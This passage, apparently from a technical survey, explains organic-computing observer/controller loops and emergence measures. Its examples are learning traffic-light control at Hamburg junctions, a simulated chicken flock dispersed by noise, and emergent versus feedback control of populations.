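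Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use a system of this kind to introduce *causal emergence*. A feature of the whole system is causally emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. "Causal" here refers to predictive power, so a positive result does not prove that the feature brings anything about. For practical use they propose this test:

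Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ,ₜ; Vₜ′)

V is the feature of the whole, Xⱼ is the state of unit j, t is the present and t′ is a later time. I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the switches, knowing whether the current count is even gives 0.53 bits about the next count, and knowing the state of any single switch gives none, so Ψ is 0.53. A positive Ψ establishes causal emergence in this sense, but a zero or negative Ψ is inconclusive.

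Rosas and colleagues tried the test on ten simulated birds that followed the flocking rules, using the centre of the flock as the feature. Ψ was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. When they did not avoid one another at all, they circled together around a slowly moving centre, and Ψ was negative even though the motion was plainly collective. The birds moved so similarly that each carried much the same information about the centre, and the formula subtracted that information once for every bird. This is a serious fault in a warning system, which may need to detect such tight clusters.

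A correction appeared in January 2026. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, reason that information shared by all n units should count once but is subtracted n times, so they add it back n − 1 times. They estimate the shared information as the smallest amount that any one unit provides. They then tested the correction on simulated flocks of ten and on six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, swimming in a tank:

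| Group | Original Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simulated flock, strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Schools of fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction removes the false negatives for the circling flock and the fish, which were visibly schooling. But Ψ is now positive in every row, including the one for strong avoidance, where Sas and colleagues describe the movement as almost random. A controller that reacted to any positive value would therefore react all the time. The ranking also depends on the correction used. The moderately avoiding flock scores highest with the first correction, but the circling flock overtakes it when Sas and colleagues also correct for information shared within smaller groups. They call for tests on more settings and other kinds of movement before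 anyone draws a firm conclusion.

Ψ also depends on a person's choice of feature, because somebody has to suspect that the centre of the flock matters before the observer can test it. Two other lines of work try to reduce the role of such choices. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) offers a theory of which scales of description add something of their own to a system's causal workings, which might help an engineer choose the resolution. A later version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), demonstrates the theory on Markov chains, which give the probability of moving from each state to every other. A full model of this kind for ten junctions with eight settings each would need about 10¹⁸ probabilities, so somebody would have to simplify it first.

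In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) seek to define emergence objectively using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that can produce them. No general procedure can calculate that length, so an observer would have to approximate it while the system runs.

### How soon each measure can give a result

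Relative emergence is the easiest of these measures to use live because it needs only one snapshot of the chosen attribute across all units, so the observer can update it with every sample. The divergence of message patterns needs two windows of data, each long enough to show a pattern but short enough that the pattern does not change within it. Tomforde and colleagues suggest a window length that is a small multiple of the interval between the controllers' decisions. A controller would then receive evidence of a reorganisation only after some of the new messages had accumulated.

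The main obstacle to using Ψ live is the amount of data it needs, because the observer has to follow every unit for long enough to estimate how well each one predicts the feature. Sas and colleagues used 10,000 frames from each recording of the fish, at 20 frames a second, which is more than eight minutes. A jam in a warehouse could form and do harm well within that time. The calculation is less of a problem, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of units and the first correction adds a single term. For now, Ψ seems better suited to analysing recordings and finding which features of a system are worth monitoring, while a simpler measure such as relative emergence triggers the alarm.

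## The control loop that decides when and how to intervene

Once the observer raises an alarm, the controller must decide whether and how to intervene. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) proposed a general design in which the units organise themselves and the controller reacts when their emergent behaviour, including unexpected behaviour, requires it.

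### From the user's goals to a revised rule

The controller needs the observer's summary, the user's goals and a list of the settings it can change. Richter writes that developers fix this list in advance and that the controller does not learn it.

The user's evaluation criteria take the form of an *objective function*. Prothmann scores a road junction by its average delay per vehicle:

D = Σ Mᵢ · dᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

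Mᵢ is the hourly traffic in signal group i, a set of lights that always change together, and dᵢ is the average delay of the vehicles in that group. If 900 vehicles an hour on a main road wait 20 seconds each and 100 on a side road wait 60, the average delay is 24 seconds. A plan that cuts the wait on the main road to 15 seconds but raises it on the side road to 100 lowers the average to 23.5, so the controller would count it as an improvement.

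A traffic engineer who disagrees can give the side road more weight or add other objectives, such as fewer stops. The engineer has to choose the weights beforehand, because without them there would be no single best plan for the junction to select when several objectives conflict.

Once it has its goals, the controller repeats these steps:

1. It compares the observer's summary with the goals. If every value is within its limits, it does nothing.
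2. Otherwise it searches its rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a *fitness* value, which reflects how well the action has worked before. Among the rules whose conditions match the situation, the controller selects the fittest.
3. It applies the action to the supervised system.
4. It waits for a fixed time so that the effect can appear. Without this pause it might repeat an action that was already working, and it could not tell which action had produced which result.
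5. It scores the new situation with the objective function and raises or lowers the fitness of the rule.
6. If no rule matched the situation, it creates a new one.

In the warehouse, for example, a rule might send newly arriving robots to another door for 30 seconds when the fingerprint indicates a jammed doorway. If the jam clears, the rule's fitness rises.

Some controllers perform only the first three steps, using a fixed table of rules. Richter points out that such a controller cannot adjust when the user's goals change, because its rules were written for the old goals.

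### What happens when the loop stops

The supervised system must be able to run, though less well, without the observer and controller. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) illustrates this with a heated room. In a conventional control loop, the controller compares the measured temperature with the target and operates the heater itself, so if it fails, nothing regulates the heat. In the organic version, the supervised system has its own simple control that reads the thermometer and runs the heater. The outer observer and controller only adjust that control, so if they fail, the heating still works.

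Prothmann's junctions follow the same principle. An ordinary traffic light controller operates the lights, and the learning components only change its settings. This partly answers the worry that a self-organising system might come to depend on a single overseer. An engineer should also be able to disconnect the learning components if they are making bad choices, without turning off the lights.

A system that keeps working after its controller fails may still be unsafe. If the controller's task was to stop lifts from bunching, they will start to bunch again. A controller could also fail just after choosing settings for an unusual situation, and those settings would stay in place unless the designer had provided a default to return to.

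### Three channels of intervention

Richter and Schmeck both distinguish three ways a controller can influence self-organising units. The three ways differ in how much they leave the units to decide.

The controller can **change the environment** in which the units operate. Schmeck's example is a speed limit in road traffic, and in Richter's simulated flock the controller uses noise. The units keep their own rules and use them to respond to the new conditions. This works only if the controller can make the change and the units can sense it. It usually preserves the most autonomy, but the result is harder to predict, and the change also affects units that were causing no trouble. It can still be coercive, since drivers cannot choose to use a closed road.

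**The controller can change who communicates with whom** by altering messages, addresses or neighbourhoods. Because units act on local information, a different network can change the whole system's behaviour even if no unit's rules change. Richter includes adding and removing units in this channel, since that also changes which units are neighbours. Prothmann's Regional Manager can set which neighbours each junction coordinates with, while the junctions keep their rules and work out the timing themselves.

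**The controller can change the units' own rules.** Schmeck lists new software, reconfigured hardware, modified skills and new local objectives. A traffic controller does this when it lengthens a junction's green phase. Changing the rules gives the most direct control and can take away the most autonomy, but how much depends on the change. A robot with one adjusted setting still makes most of its own decisions, while dictating its every movement would end self-organisation. The controller also needs access to each unit's internals, which may be impossible when the units belong to different owners.

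### Learning live and learning in simulation

The loop depends on good rules, and the controller has to learn many of them. It could learn by trying actions on the supervised system, but Prothmann warns that randomly created traffic signal plans would drastically increase delays in the vast majority of cases. Training before installation avoids this, but covers only the situations that someone thought to include. The observer/controller design therefore divides learning between two levels.

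Level 1 works live, and in Prothmann's junctions it is a *learning classifier system*, a program that keeps a set of if-then rules, called classifiers, and uses rewards to learn which ones to rely on. Prothmann adapted a widely studied version called XCS. Each rule's condition gives a range of traffic for every signal group, and its action is a signal plan. With the recommended setting, a new rule covers traffic within 60 vehicles per hour per lane of the level it was made for. A rule made for 400 vehicles an hour on a single-lane approach therefore covers 340 to 460, and it applies only if the traffic in every other signal group is also within range.

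Each rule also stores a predicted delay, the typical error of that prediction and a fitness value. When several rules match, the junction averages the predictions for each plan, giving fitter rules more weight, and selects the plan with the lowest average. The plan then runs for at least two signal cycles (complete sequences of greens and reds). Afterwards, the junction uses the measured delay to correct the stored values.

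Level 2 creates new plans without trying them on the road. It uses an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search method that starts with random candidates, keeps the better ones, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. In one of Prothmann's configurations, the algorithm began with 16 signal plans and created 24 more in each of 64 rounds, so it evaluated 1,552 plans before recommending one.

Such a search can take several minutes if each evaluation requires a traffic simulation, and the junction cannot wait that long. If no rule matches the current traffic, level 1 finds the rule made for the most similar traffic, checks that its plan can handle the number of vehicles, then copies the rule and widens the copy's condition. If no known plan can handle the traffic, the junction uses a default. Meanwhile, level 2 searches for a better plan for the next time similar traffic occurs.

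### When the simulation is wrong

The best plan in a simulation may not be the best one on the road. Level 1 can correct small errors. If the simulation predicted a delay of 25 seconds and the measured delay is 40, Level 1 increases the stored prediction, and the junction becomes less likely to select that plan again.

This correction comes only after the bad plan has delayed real drivers. That may be acceptable when the delay is a few seconds, but it is too late when a single wrong action could injure someone. Rare situations are a particular problem because a rule that the controller uses once a year is corrected only once a year.

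Level 1 can also choose only among the plans that level 2 supplies. If the simulation leaves out a bus stop where waiting buses block a lane, for example, every plan may give that lane too little green time, and reordering the plans will not fix the mistake. Richter accepts that when the model differs too much from reality, fine-tuning is not enough and the model itself needs updating.

Some machines can revise their own models. Richter describes a walking robot that infers its own structure by comparing its movements with what its sensors register. If it loses a leg, it revises its model of itself and develops a different gait. Prothmann cautions that recalibrating a model can be tedious, especially while the system is running.

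### Organic Traffic Control at single junctions

Organic Traffic Control, the system in Prothmann's thesis, is the main application of this design. Each junction counts vehicles, for example with wire loops in the road surface, and estimates the traffic in each signal group from the last ten signal cycles. It also estimates the average delay, which loops at a single point cannot measure directly.

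In the experiments on single junctions, the controller could change the length of the signal cycle, up to 120 seconds, and the duration of each phase. It could not change the order of the phases or the transitions between them, and every phase kept a minimum green time. The traffic light controller's built-in safety checks also stayed active. A poor choice could therefore make drivers wait longer but could not give conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

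Prothmann tested the system on computer models of two junctions in Hamburg, the three-armed K7 and the busier, four-armed K3. Traffic followed a real workday census from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. Prothmann compared the system with the city's own signal plans, which switch from a morning to an afternoon plan at noon. Each test started without any learned rules, covered three consecutive days, and was run ten times with different random variations.

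The level 2 search evaluated its candidate plans in one of two ways. One was Webster's formula, a standard approximation that calculates delay from traffic volumes and green times. The other was a detailed traffic simulator that models individual vehicles. The average delay fell in every case:

| Junction and method of evaluating plans | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7, Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
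| K7, traffic simulator | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| K3, Webster's formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| K3, traffic simulator | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

Most of the improvement came on the first day, while the junctions were still building up their rules. The main benefit on later days was fewer searches for new plans. At K7, with the simulator, searches fell from about 131 on the first day to 29 on the third.

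The results with Webster's formula are more informative about the problem of wrong models. In the other tests, the same simulator was both the "real" road and the model for evaluating plans, so the model may have been unrealistically accurate. Prothmann used different random variations for each and gave the controller only data that real detectors could supply, but the road and the model still rested on the same assumptions about drivers. Webster's formula is a much simpler model than the simulated road, yet it led to almost the same savings. This is some evidence that two-level learning can tolerate a simplified model, at least for a quantity as well understood as delay at traffic lights.

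The observer also caused a failure at K3. At the start of the morning rush, the junction did slightly worse than the city's plan because traffic was rising faster than the ten-cycle average could reflect. The controller was choosing plans for traffic that had already changed. A shorter averaging period would let it respond sooner but would also make it react more to random fluctuations. Later versions of the system added traffic forecasts so that junctions could change plans in advance.

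The savings are relative to a simple timetable with two plans, and the learning junctions needed extra detectors. The real K3 also adjusts some green times to traffic, whereas the simulated version held these at their maximum. All three days had the same underlying traffic pattern, with no accident or football match, although such events were a reason for building the system. Prothmann did not calibrate the models to match the real junctions in detail. *Organic traffic light control for urban road networks*, a journal article on an organic system of this kind, also relies on simulation. The experiments support the claim that the loop can learn good plans for an ordinary day without testing them on drivers, but they do not show how it would cope with unusual traffic.

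### One controller or many

A single junction needs only one observer and one controller. For a whole network, designers can use a central pair, give each unit its own pair, or combine the two in several levels. The choice affects how much data has to travel, what a failure does and where a person can step in:

| Arrangement | Data traffic | Effect of a failed controller | Where a person can step in |
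|---|---|---|---|
| Central | All measurements go to one place | The whole system loses its supervision | At one point, with a view of everything |
| Distributed | Neighbours exchange data locally | One unit loses its supervision | At each unit separately |
| Multi-level | Units send summaries upwards | Lower levels continue with less coordination | At the top for general goals, lower down for single units |

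Richter argues that as a system grows, a central controller runs out of the memory and computing power to direct every unit individually. It handles growth better by directing groups of units. In a multi-level system, goals become more general at each higher level, much as senior managers in a company leave detailed decisions to others.

Distributed controllers can outperform a central one, even though each has a limited view. Richter reports an experiment in which agents shared resources in four scenarios with increasing levels of conflict. The central controller did better only where there was little conflict, and the distributed controllers were more efficient as conflict increased. The researchers had expected the central controller to do at least as well as the distributed ones in every scenario.

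Human control is the strongest reason to keep some central element. Richter holds that developers must always be able to guarantee "ultimate human control" in case unexpected behaviour emerges, and therefore focuses on the central arrangement. With purely distributed controllers, anyone who wanted to change the whole network's behaviour would have to reach every unit or rely on the units to pass the instruction on.

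Prothmann tested both a distributed and a multi-level arrangement for green waves. In the distributed version, each junction identifies its busiest traffic movement and asks the neighbour from which that traffic comes to be its partner. The neighbour agrees if its own busiest movement leads towards the junction that asked. The partners then adopt the longest signal cycle that any of them would have chosen alone, so that each has enough capacity. Finally, each junction calculates its *offset*, the delay between the start of the first junction's green phase and its own:

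oᵢ = (oᵢ₋₁ + d − q) mod C

Here oᵢ₋₁ is the previous junction's offset, d is the driving time from there, q is the time waiting cars take to clear, and C is the shared cycle length. "Mod C" means the count restarts after each full cycle. If the driving time from the first junction is 25 seconds and the queue takes 5 seconds to clear, the second junction turns green 20 seconds after the first. If the next stretch takes 30 seconds and the queue there also takes 5 seconds to clear, the third junction turns green 45 seconds after the first.

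On a simulated grid of six junctions, coordination reduced stops by 9.3% over four hours but left average travel time unchanged. The longer shared cycles made drivers wait longer at red lights, which cancelled out the time they saved by stopping less often. When the main direction of traffic reversed halfway through, the benefit disappeared until the junctions had found new partners. The baseline was the same learning junctions without coordination, so these figures do not measure the improvement over fixed-time control.

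Local agreement can also produce a poor pattern for the network as a whole. Prothmann designed a second test on the same grid to show this. Three streams ran south, each through two junctions, and two ran east, each through three. The junctions coordinated the southbound traffic because the busiest single stream, with 1,035 vehicles an hour, ran south. Vehicles arrive at the first junction at random, so a green wave helps them only at later junctions. Coordinating the three southbound streams could therefore help each vehicle once, or about 1,900 times an hour in total. Coordinating the two eastbound streams, which carried 775 vehicles an hour each, could help each vehicle twice, or 3,100 times an hour in total. No junction had enough information to compare the totals for the two directions.

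The Regional Manager combines the junctions' traffic counts, makes the comparison and tells the junctions which streams to coordinate. With the manager, stops fell by 15.7%, compared with 7.6% when the junctions chose their own partners. Travel time rose by 0.6% with the manager but fell by 2.4% without it. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether the user cares more about stops or travel time. The manager needs to contact the junctions only every few minutes, and if it fails, they go back to choosing their own partners.

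## An experiment: breaking up harmful clusters in a simulated flock

Prothmann's simulations used a control loop to choose signal plans at road junctions, where a bad choice made drivers wait longer. Richter tried the same kind of loop on a harsher case, a flock of simulated chickens that peck their wounded members to death. The chickens have no rule for forming a crowd, but one forms around each wounded chicken and usually kills it. The controller can break up the crowd only by making a noise, which can also kill chickens.

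### How the crowd forms

The model came from a project between Leibniz University Hannover and the University of Veterinary Medicine Hannover. Richter reports that in densely stocked cages, hens that chase and peck injured birds can cause the loss of up to half the animals.

Forty chickens move on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, with four feeding troughs as obstacles. In each time step, a chicken can move to a free neighbouring cell or stay where it is. It has up to 100 units of energy and dies when it has none left. All the chickens follow the same local rules:

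- A healthy chicken wanders at random until it perceives, within 15 cells, either a wounded chicken or another chicken that is already following one. It then moves as close as it can, and pecks once it is next to the wounded chicken.
- A wounded chicken tries to get away from the others. Each peck costs it one unit of energy, and each step without a peck restores one.
- A chicken that hears the noise leaves the noisy cells as fast as it can. It then wanders for five steps without reacting to wounded chickens.

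The program keeps introducing wounded chickens with 70 to 80 units of energy, and it replaces every chicken that dies.

Chickens also follow other followers, so the crowd attracts some that are too far away to perceive the wounded chicken. This is positive feedback, as on an ant trail. A wounded chicken with attackers on all eight sides loses eight units per step and dies within about ten steps. The crowd then disperses until the next chase. Without control, an average of 336 chickens died in 10,000 steps.

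### A noise that can also kill

The observer calculates relative emergence, the entropy-based measure of order, for the chickens' columns, rows and headings. It also reports the average position of the flock, where the controller centres the noise, but it has no data on the chickens' energy.

The controller chooses how long the noise lasts and how intense it is. A more intense noise covers a larger area. Richter decided against changing the chickens' rules, because nobody could change the genes of real chickens, and against wounding the chickens that peck most, because the controller was meant to save chickens. Noise changes only the environment. But it also drains energy from every chicken within range, so a noise that is too intense or too long can kill them.

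Even a well-chosen noise interrupts the pecking only briefly. A chicken with 75 units of energy needs 25 steps without a peck to recover fully, and a five-step noise plus the five steps of wandering that follow give it roughly ten. Some chickens therefore needed several noises, and some were unlucky because their attackers fled in the same direction as they did.

### Fixed rules that helped and fixed rules that harmed

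Richter first tested controllers that could not learn. Each made a noise of fixed duration and intensity whenever the flock looked too ordered, meaning that the values for both columns and rows had reached their thresholds or the value for headings had reached 0.3. Six thresholds for columns, six for rows, three durations and six intensities gave 648 settings, including 108 with an intensity of 0, which made no noise. Richter ran each setting 20 times, for 10,000 steps each time.

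The best setting reduced the average number of deaths from 336 to 91. It used a threshold of 0.2 for both columns and rows, and a noise of the highest intensity, 50, for the shortest duration, five steps. The next best setting led to 108 deaths. The ten best settings all used the shortest duration.

Other settings did much less good, and some did harm. These are the average deaths for five-step noises with the row threshold at 0.2, compared with 336 for silence:

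| Column threshold | Intensity 10 | Intensity 20 | Intensity 30 | Intensity 40 | Intensity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 264 | 177 | 169 | 117 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 267 | 169 | 229 | 240 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 299 | 223 | 316 | 333 | 312 |
| 0.6 | 310 | 241 | 346 | 355 | 351 |

With a threshold of 0.2, louder noises generally saved more chickens. With a threshold of 0.6, noise at an intensity of 20 still prevented about 95 deaths, but noise at an intensity of 40 caused about 19 more deaths than making no noise. If an engineer had chosen the best loudness for the low threshold and then raised the threshold, perhaps to disturb the flock less often, the controller would have become harmful.

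This is probably because a higher threshold lets a dense crowd form before the noise starts. Richter points out that chickens in the middle of a crowd cannot leave until the cells around them are free, so they stay in the noise longest. The wounded chicken is usually among them and has already lost energy. Timing may not be the whole explanation, though. For intensities of 10 and 20, raising the column threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 left the average number of deaths unchanged. This suggests that headings were triggering nearly all the noises at these thresholds, so the controllers may have reacted to the wrong sign as well as too late.

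Interventions can do harm in much less artificial systems. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied software agents based on language models, with a second model that predicted failure and intervened during the task. They describe the effect on the success rate as:

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Here p is the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of would-be successes that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, p was about 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56, which gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same r and d would have meant a loss of 22 points.

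Given one failing and one successful run, the second model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. But undoing the actions it flagged cut one agent's success on a question-answering test from 64% to 38%. The same trade-off applies to Richter's controllers, but the death counts show only the difference between the number of chickens saved and the number killed by noise. A controller with 300 deaths might have saved 36 chickens and killed none, or saved 100 and killed 64.

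### Learning when to make a noise

Finding the best fixed rule took about 130 million simulated steps, and an engineer would have to repeat the search if the flock changed. Richter therefore tested whether a controller could learn while the flock was running. The controller used XCS, the type of learning classifier system that Prothmann adapted for traffic lights, and started without any rules. It chose a new action as soon as the previous one ended. Each action earned 40 points, minus 10 for every chicken that died during it.

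With 90 possible actions, the controller failed to improve steadily even over a million steps. Richter cut the list to 15, combining durations of five to nine steps with intensities of 0, 10 and 20. This made learning possible but excluded the loud noises that had worked best. For a fair comparison, Richter set the learner against the best fixed rule that used only these 15 actions. The average numbers of deaths were:

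| Time steps | Learning controller | Best fixed rule with the same actions | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 17 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 166 | 336 |
| 100,000 | 1,348 | 1,755 | 3,323 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,210 | 17,676 | 32,692 |

The learner did worse than the fixed rule at first and overtook it somewhere between 5,000 and 7,500 steps. After a million steps it had about 31% fewer deaths. But it still averaged 12 deaths per 1,000 steps, whereas the best unrestricted fixed rule had averaged 9 over 10,000 steps. Part of the gap may be because the learner kept trying randomly chosen actions throughout the run.

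Richter also reports that the learner needed more than twice as many interventions as the fixed rule. That count seems to include silent actions, so it probably exaggerates how often the learner made a noise, and the true frequency is unclear. The learner's actions lasted seven steps on average and followed one another without a pause, so it took about 143 actions per 1,000 steps. This is close to the reported number of interventions, which fell from 158 to 140 per 1,000 steps.

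Doing nothing was also an awkward choice for this learner, because it had to do so for at least five steps, even if a cluster began to form on the second. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a controller that learns when to intervene separately from how strongly, and compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing.

### What the designer's knowledge added

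In another version, Richter set the thresholds by hand, and the controller learned only which of the 15 actions to take once the flock reached them. With the best thresholds, deaths over 10,000 steps fell to 81, compared with 160 for the controller that learned everything. This was also slightly better than the 91 deaths under the best fixed rule, although the learner could not use loud noises.

Richter concludes that knowing in advance which situations are critical improves learning, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that knowledge. The best thresholds were 0.1 for both columns and rows. Forty chickens scattered at random would have a value of about 0.12, so thresholds this low cannot have filtered out many situations. Stricter thresholds filtered out more but led to more deaths: 101 with both at 0.2 and 140 with both at 0.3. Richter had also changed the reward, which now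 grew with the time until the next alarm and counted deaths up to that point. Some of the improvement may have come from this better description of the goal, which is a different kind of designer knowledge.

The benefit of learning the response is clearer. With thresholds of 0.2 for columns and 0.3 for rows, the best fixed rule within the 15 actions led to 166 deaths. A learner with the same thresholds and actions reduced this to 135, presumably because it could vary the noise with the situation.

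Designers can also help by dividing up the learning task. Richter had one learner set the duration of the noise and another its intensity. They started more slowly than a single learner and ended no better, because the right duration depends on the intensity. In another version, three learners each watched one emergence value and voted for or against a noise, and a fourth turned the votes into an action. These four learned faster than the single learner and achieved better results. To divide a task well, a designer therefore has to know which parts are independent, but Richter notes that this is often unknown in advance.

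### Trial runs and a simpler measure

Richter expected trial runs in a simulation to help as well. Whenever the learner met an unfamiliar situation, the program copied the whole flock, tried each of the 15 actions once in the copy, and used the number of deaths as a first estimate of how good the action was. The copy was exact, so there was no model error. Even so, the trials saved at most one or two chickens per 1,000 steps and did not reduce the number of interventions.

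Richter offers several explanations. A rule applies to many situations that have similar emergence values but different energy levels, so one trial is a poor guide to the next case. Most trials ended with very few deaths, so many actions scored the same. Experience also soon outweighed the first estimate. Simulation may have been more useful at Prothmann's junctions because they relied on it for all their new plans.

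Replacing the entropy measure with Richter's simpler one, which gives the most crowded of nine squares, did not help either. The learner that used Richter's measure may have done better at first, but it ended with more deaths than the one that used entropy.

### From simulated chickens to real systems

Richter did not propose using the noise on real poultry farms, where it would be risky. *Why Do Hens Pile?* (Gray, Davies and colleagues, 2020) describes how a disturbance can make hens panic and crowd together, smothering more than 20 birds at a time. According to *Welfare of broilers on farm*, the loudness of a sudden noise does not directly determine how severe such a pile-up is. A frightening signal could therefore create the cluster it was meant to disperse. Richter's simulated chickens cannot pile up in this way because their rules always send them out of the noise.

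The chickens were meant to represent robots or other simple technical agents, and Richter argues that the results should apply to similar groups. A simulation of the lifts that bunch together provides some support for this. The controller made delayed lifts skip some calls so that they could catch up, which reduced bunching and improved performance. However, this evidence also comes only from a simulation, and it involved no learning.

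The flock was also unusually easy to supervise, because the observer saw every chicken at every step and the noise always worked as ordered. Richter suggests testing a faulty noise emitter but doesn't report doing so. Centring the noise on the flock's average position makes sense only if there is one main crowd, because with two crowds on opposite sides of the cage, the noise would fall between them.

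Later work suggests that control can still be possible when units have limited sight or differ from one another. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (Di Bernardo, 2026) reviews methods for steering how densely agents are spread across a space. Some are proven to work when each agent senses only its surroundings, or to keep the error within a known limit when agents differ. Experiments with up to 100 agents, a few of them physical robots and the rest virtual, confirmed the basic approach. These methods can reduce the remaining error by controlling the agents more forcefully. In Richter's flock, however, a more forceful intervention sometimes killed more chickens than it saved, so the proofs are of little use where the intervention itself does damage.

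A limited sensing range can also make control abruptly harder. *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (2023) models herders that must drive other agents to a goal but can sense only those nearby. Below a critical density of these agents, the number of herders needed rises significantly. A controller tested only on a crowded flock could therefore fail on a sparse one.

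The death counts and thresholds should not be applied to other systems, since the thresholds depend on the number of chickens and the size of the grid. The warning about harm applies to any system where an intervention can damage the units it is supposed to protect. An engineer can check for this before deployment by running the system with and without the controller, as Richter did. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a similar pilot of 50 tasks to estimate how many failures an intervention would prevent and how many it would cause.

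## Choosing local rules that produce the wanted group behaviour

Richter's controller used noise to break up a crowd of chickens after it had formed, but different local rules could have prevented the crowd. *Emergent control* tries to prevent such problems by choosing the rules beforehand. Designers translate a goal for the whole system into local rules for the units and let the group behaviour emerge, with no controller measuring the whole. Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011), in *Emergent Control*, present this as a way to reconcile self-organisation with a user's wish for control. In their design, a *translator* turns the user's goal into rules or settings for the units, but receives no information about how the whole system then behaves.

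### Two mechanisms with the same equation

In their first example, a system contains x objects of one type and the user wants xᵣ of them. A feedback controller counts the objects and adds or removes some in proportion to the gap:

dx/dt = k(xᵣ − x)

The constant k sets the speed of the correction. In the emergent version, nobody counts. New objects appear at a constant rate of k·xᵣ, and each existing object vanishes at random at a rate of k. With x objects present, k·x of them vanish per unit of time on average, so:

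dx/dt = k·xᵣ − k·x = k(xᵣ − x)

Suppose that the user wants 100 objects and that k is 0.1 per second. The two mechanisms then produce these changes per second:

| Objects present | Feedback controller | Emergent: objects created | Emergent: objects vanishing | Net change in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | adds 5 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 100 | does nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | removes 2 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

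Once there are 100 objects, the feedback controller can stop acting, while the emergent version keeps creating ten objects and losing ten every second. Raising k makes the emergent version respond faster but also increases the number of operations. At k = 1, maintaining 100 objects would take 200 operations a second instead of 20.

The two systems share an equation, but they also differ in how they respond to drift. A feedback controller compares a count with a target, so if k changes, the system still ends up with 100 objects, though it gets there faster or slower. In the emergent version, the target exists only as the ratio of the creation rate to the removal rate. If the removal rate rises from 0.1 to 0.125 while creation stays at ten a second, the population settles at 80, and no component detects an error. Feedback control is instead vulnerable to measurement errors. A counter that misses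 a fifth of the objects would leave the system with 125.

### The grid test

Because the equation cannot distinguish between the two methods, Dittrich and Kreyssig compared them in a more detailed simulation. They used a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each able to hold one molecule. The grid started empty with a goal of 2,500 molecules, which they raised to 5,000 after 30 steps.

Emergent control reached each goal almost at once. Feedback control took at least 20 steps to reach an acceptable number and kept oscillating around 2,500, then oscillated more strongly around 5,000. However, it needed far fewer operations. Dittrich and Kreyssig conclude that feedback control tends to need fewer operations but also to become unstable when a system is large and decentralised.

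The set-up explains much of this. The test used k = 1, so every molecule vanished at every step. The emergent version in effect emptied the grid and refilled a quarter of it at random, so it was almost bound to be fast. Emptying and refilling the grid takes about 5,000 operations a step for the first goal and 10,000 for the second. The feedback controller counted the molecules in 83 of the 100 columns but could add or remove them only at the opposite edge, and added molecules then had to wander across the grid. Molecules it had just added would not yet have reached the counted columns, so it probably kept adding more and overshot. If it could have placed molecules anywhere, the same equation would have closed the gap in a single step.

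The test therefore compares acting in every cell with acting from one edge. This reasonably represents a large system that a controller can reach at only a few points, but it does not show that emergent control is steadier in general.

The figures for control effort are also incomplete, because they count only the creation and deletion of molecules. They leave out diffusion, which only the feedback version needed, and measurement. The feedback controller read 8,300 cells at every step. If reading a cell counted the same as changing one, measurement alone would exceed the figure for emergent control at the first goal, but not at the second. The figures also leave out work done under emergent control, where every cell has to check whether it is occupied and draw a random number. Dittrich and Kreyssig call this quantitative analysis "not convincing yet".

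### Measuring a relation and reading it backwards

The first example is unusually easy because a formula links the rule to the result. The second, which has no known formula, uses the *seceder model*, a population of numbers that splits into clusters. At each step the program picks three members at random, finds the one furthest from their average, and copies it with a small random change. The copy replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. If the three are 2, 3 and 10, their average is 5, so the program copies the 10, perhaps as 10.7.

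Even if every member starts at zero, clusters form, because members that differ from the others are copied more. The user wants a certain number of clusters and does not mind which members are in each. The rule does not refer to clusters, and the number of clusters cannot be worked out from any single member's value.

Dittrich and Kreyssig found that the number of clusters depends on the size of the population. They ran the model at many sizes and recorded how many clusters each produced, so a user who asks for three clusters gets the population size that produced three in the trials. Comparing four members at a time instead of three also changes the number of clusters, which gave the designers a second setting to adjust.

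This method is widely usable because it doesn't require understanding why the relation holds. However, the measured relation is reliable only for conditions like those of the trials, and a size that gives three clusters on average may give two or four in a particular run. Somebody must also be able to change the setting, and while adding numbers to a list is trivial, adding robots to a swarm means buying them.

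Dittrich and Kreyssig argue that it is unclear how a feedback controller could raise or lower the number of clusters, but their own measurements suggest a way. Once the effect of population size on clustering is known, a controller could count the clusters and adjust the population size.

### Deriving, copying, testing and searching

Most practical goals are harder to translate into local rules than a number of objects. *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence* (Noël and Zambonelli, 2015) gives the example of robots that search an unknown building for victims, where securing each victim takes several robots. The robots should spread out if the victims are scattered, and more robots should gather wherever victims are in groups. No robot can communicate across the whole building, so the goal "secure everyone quickly" does not translate into an instruction for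 one robot.

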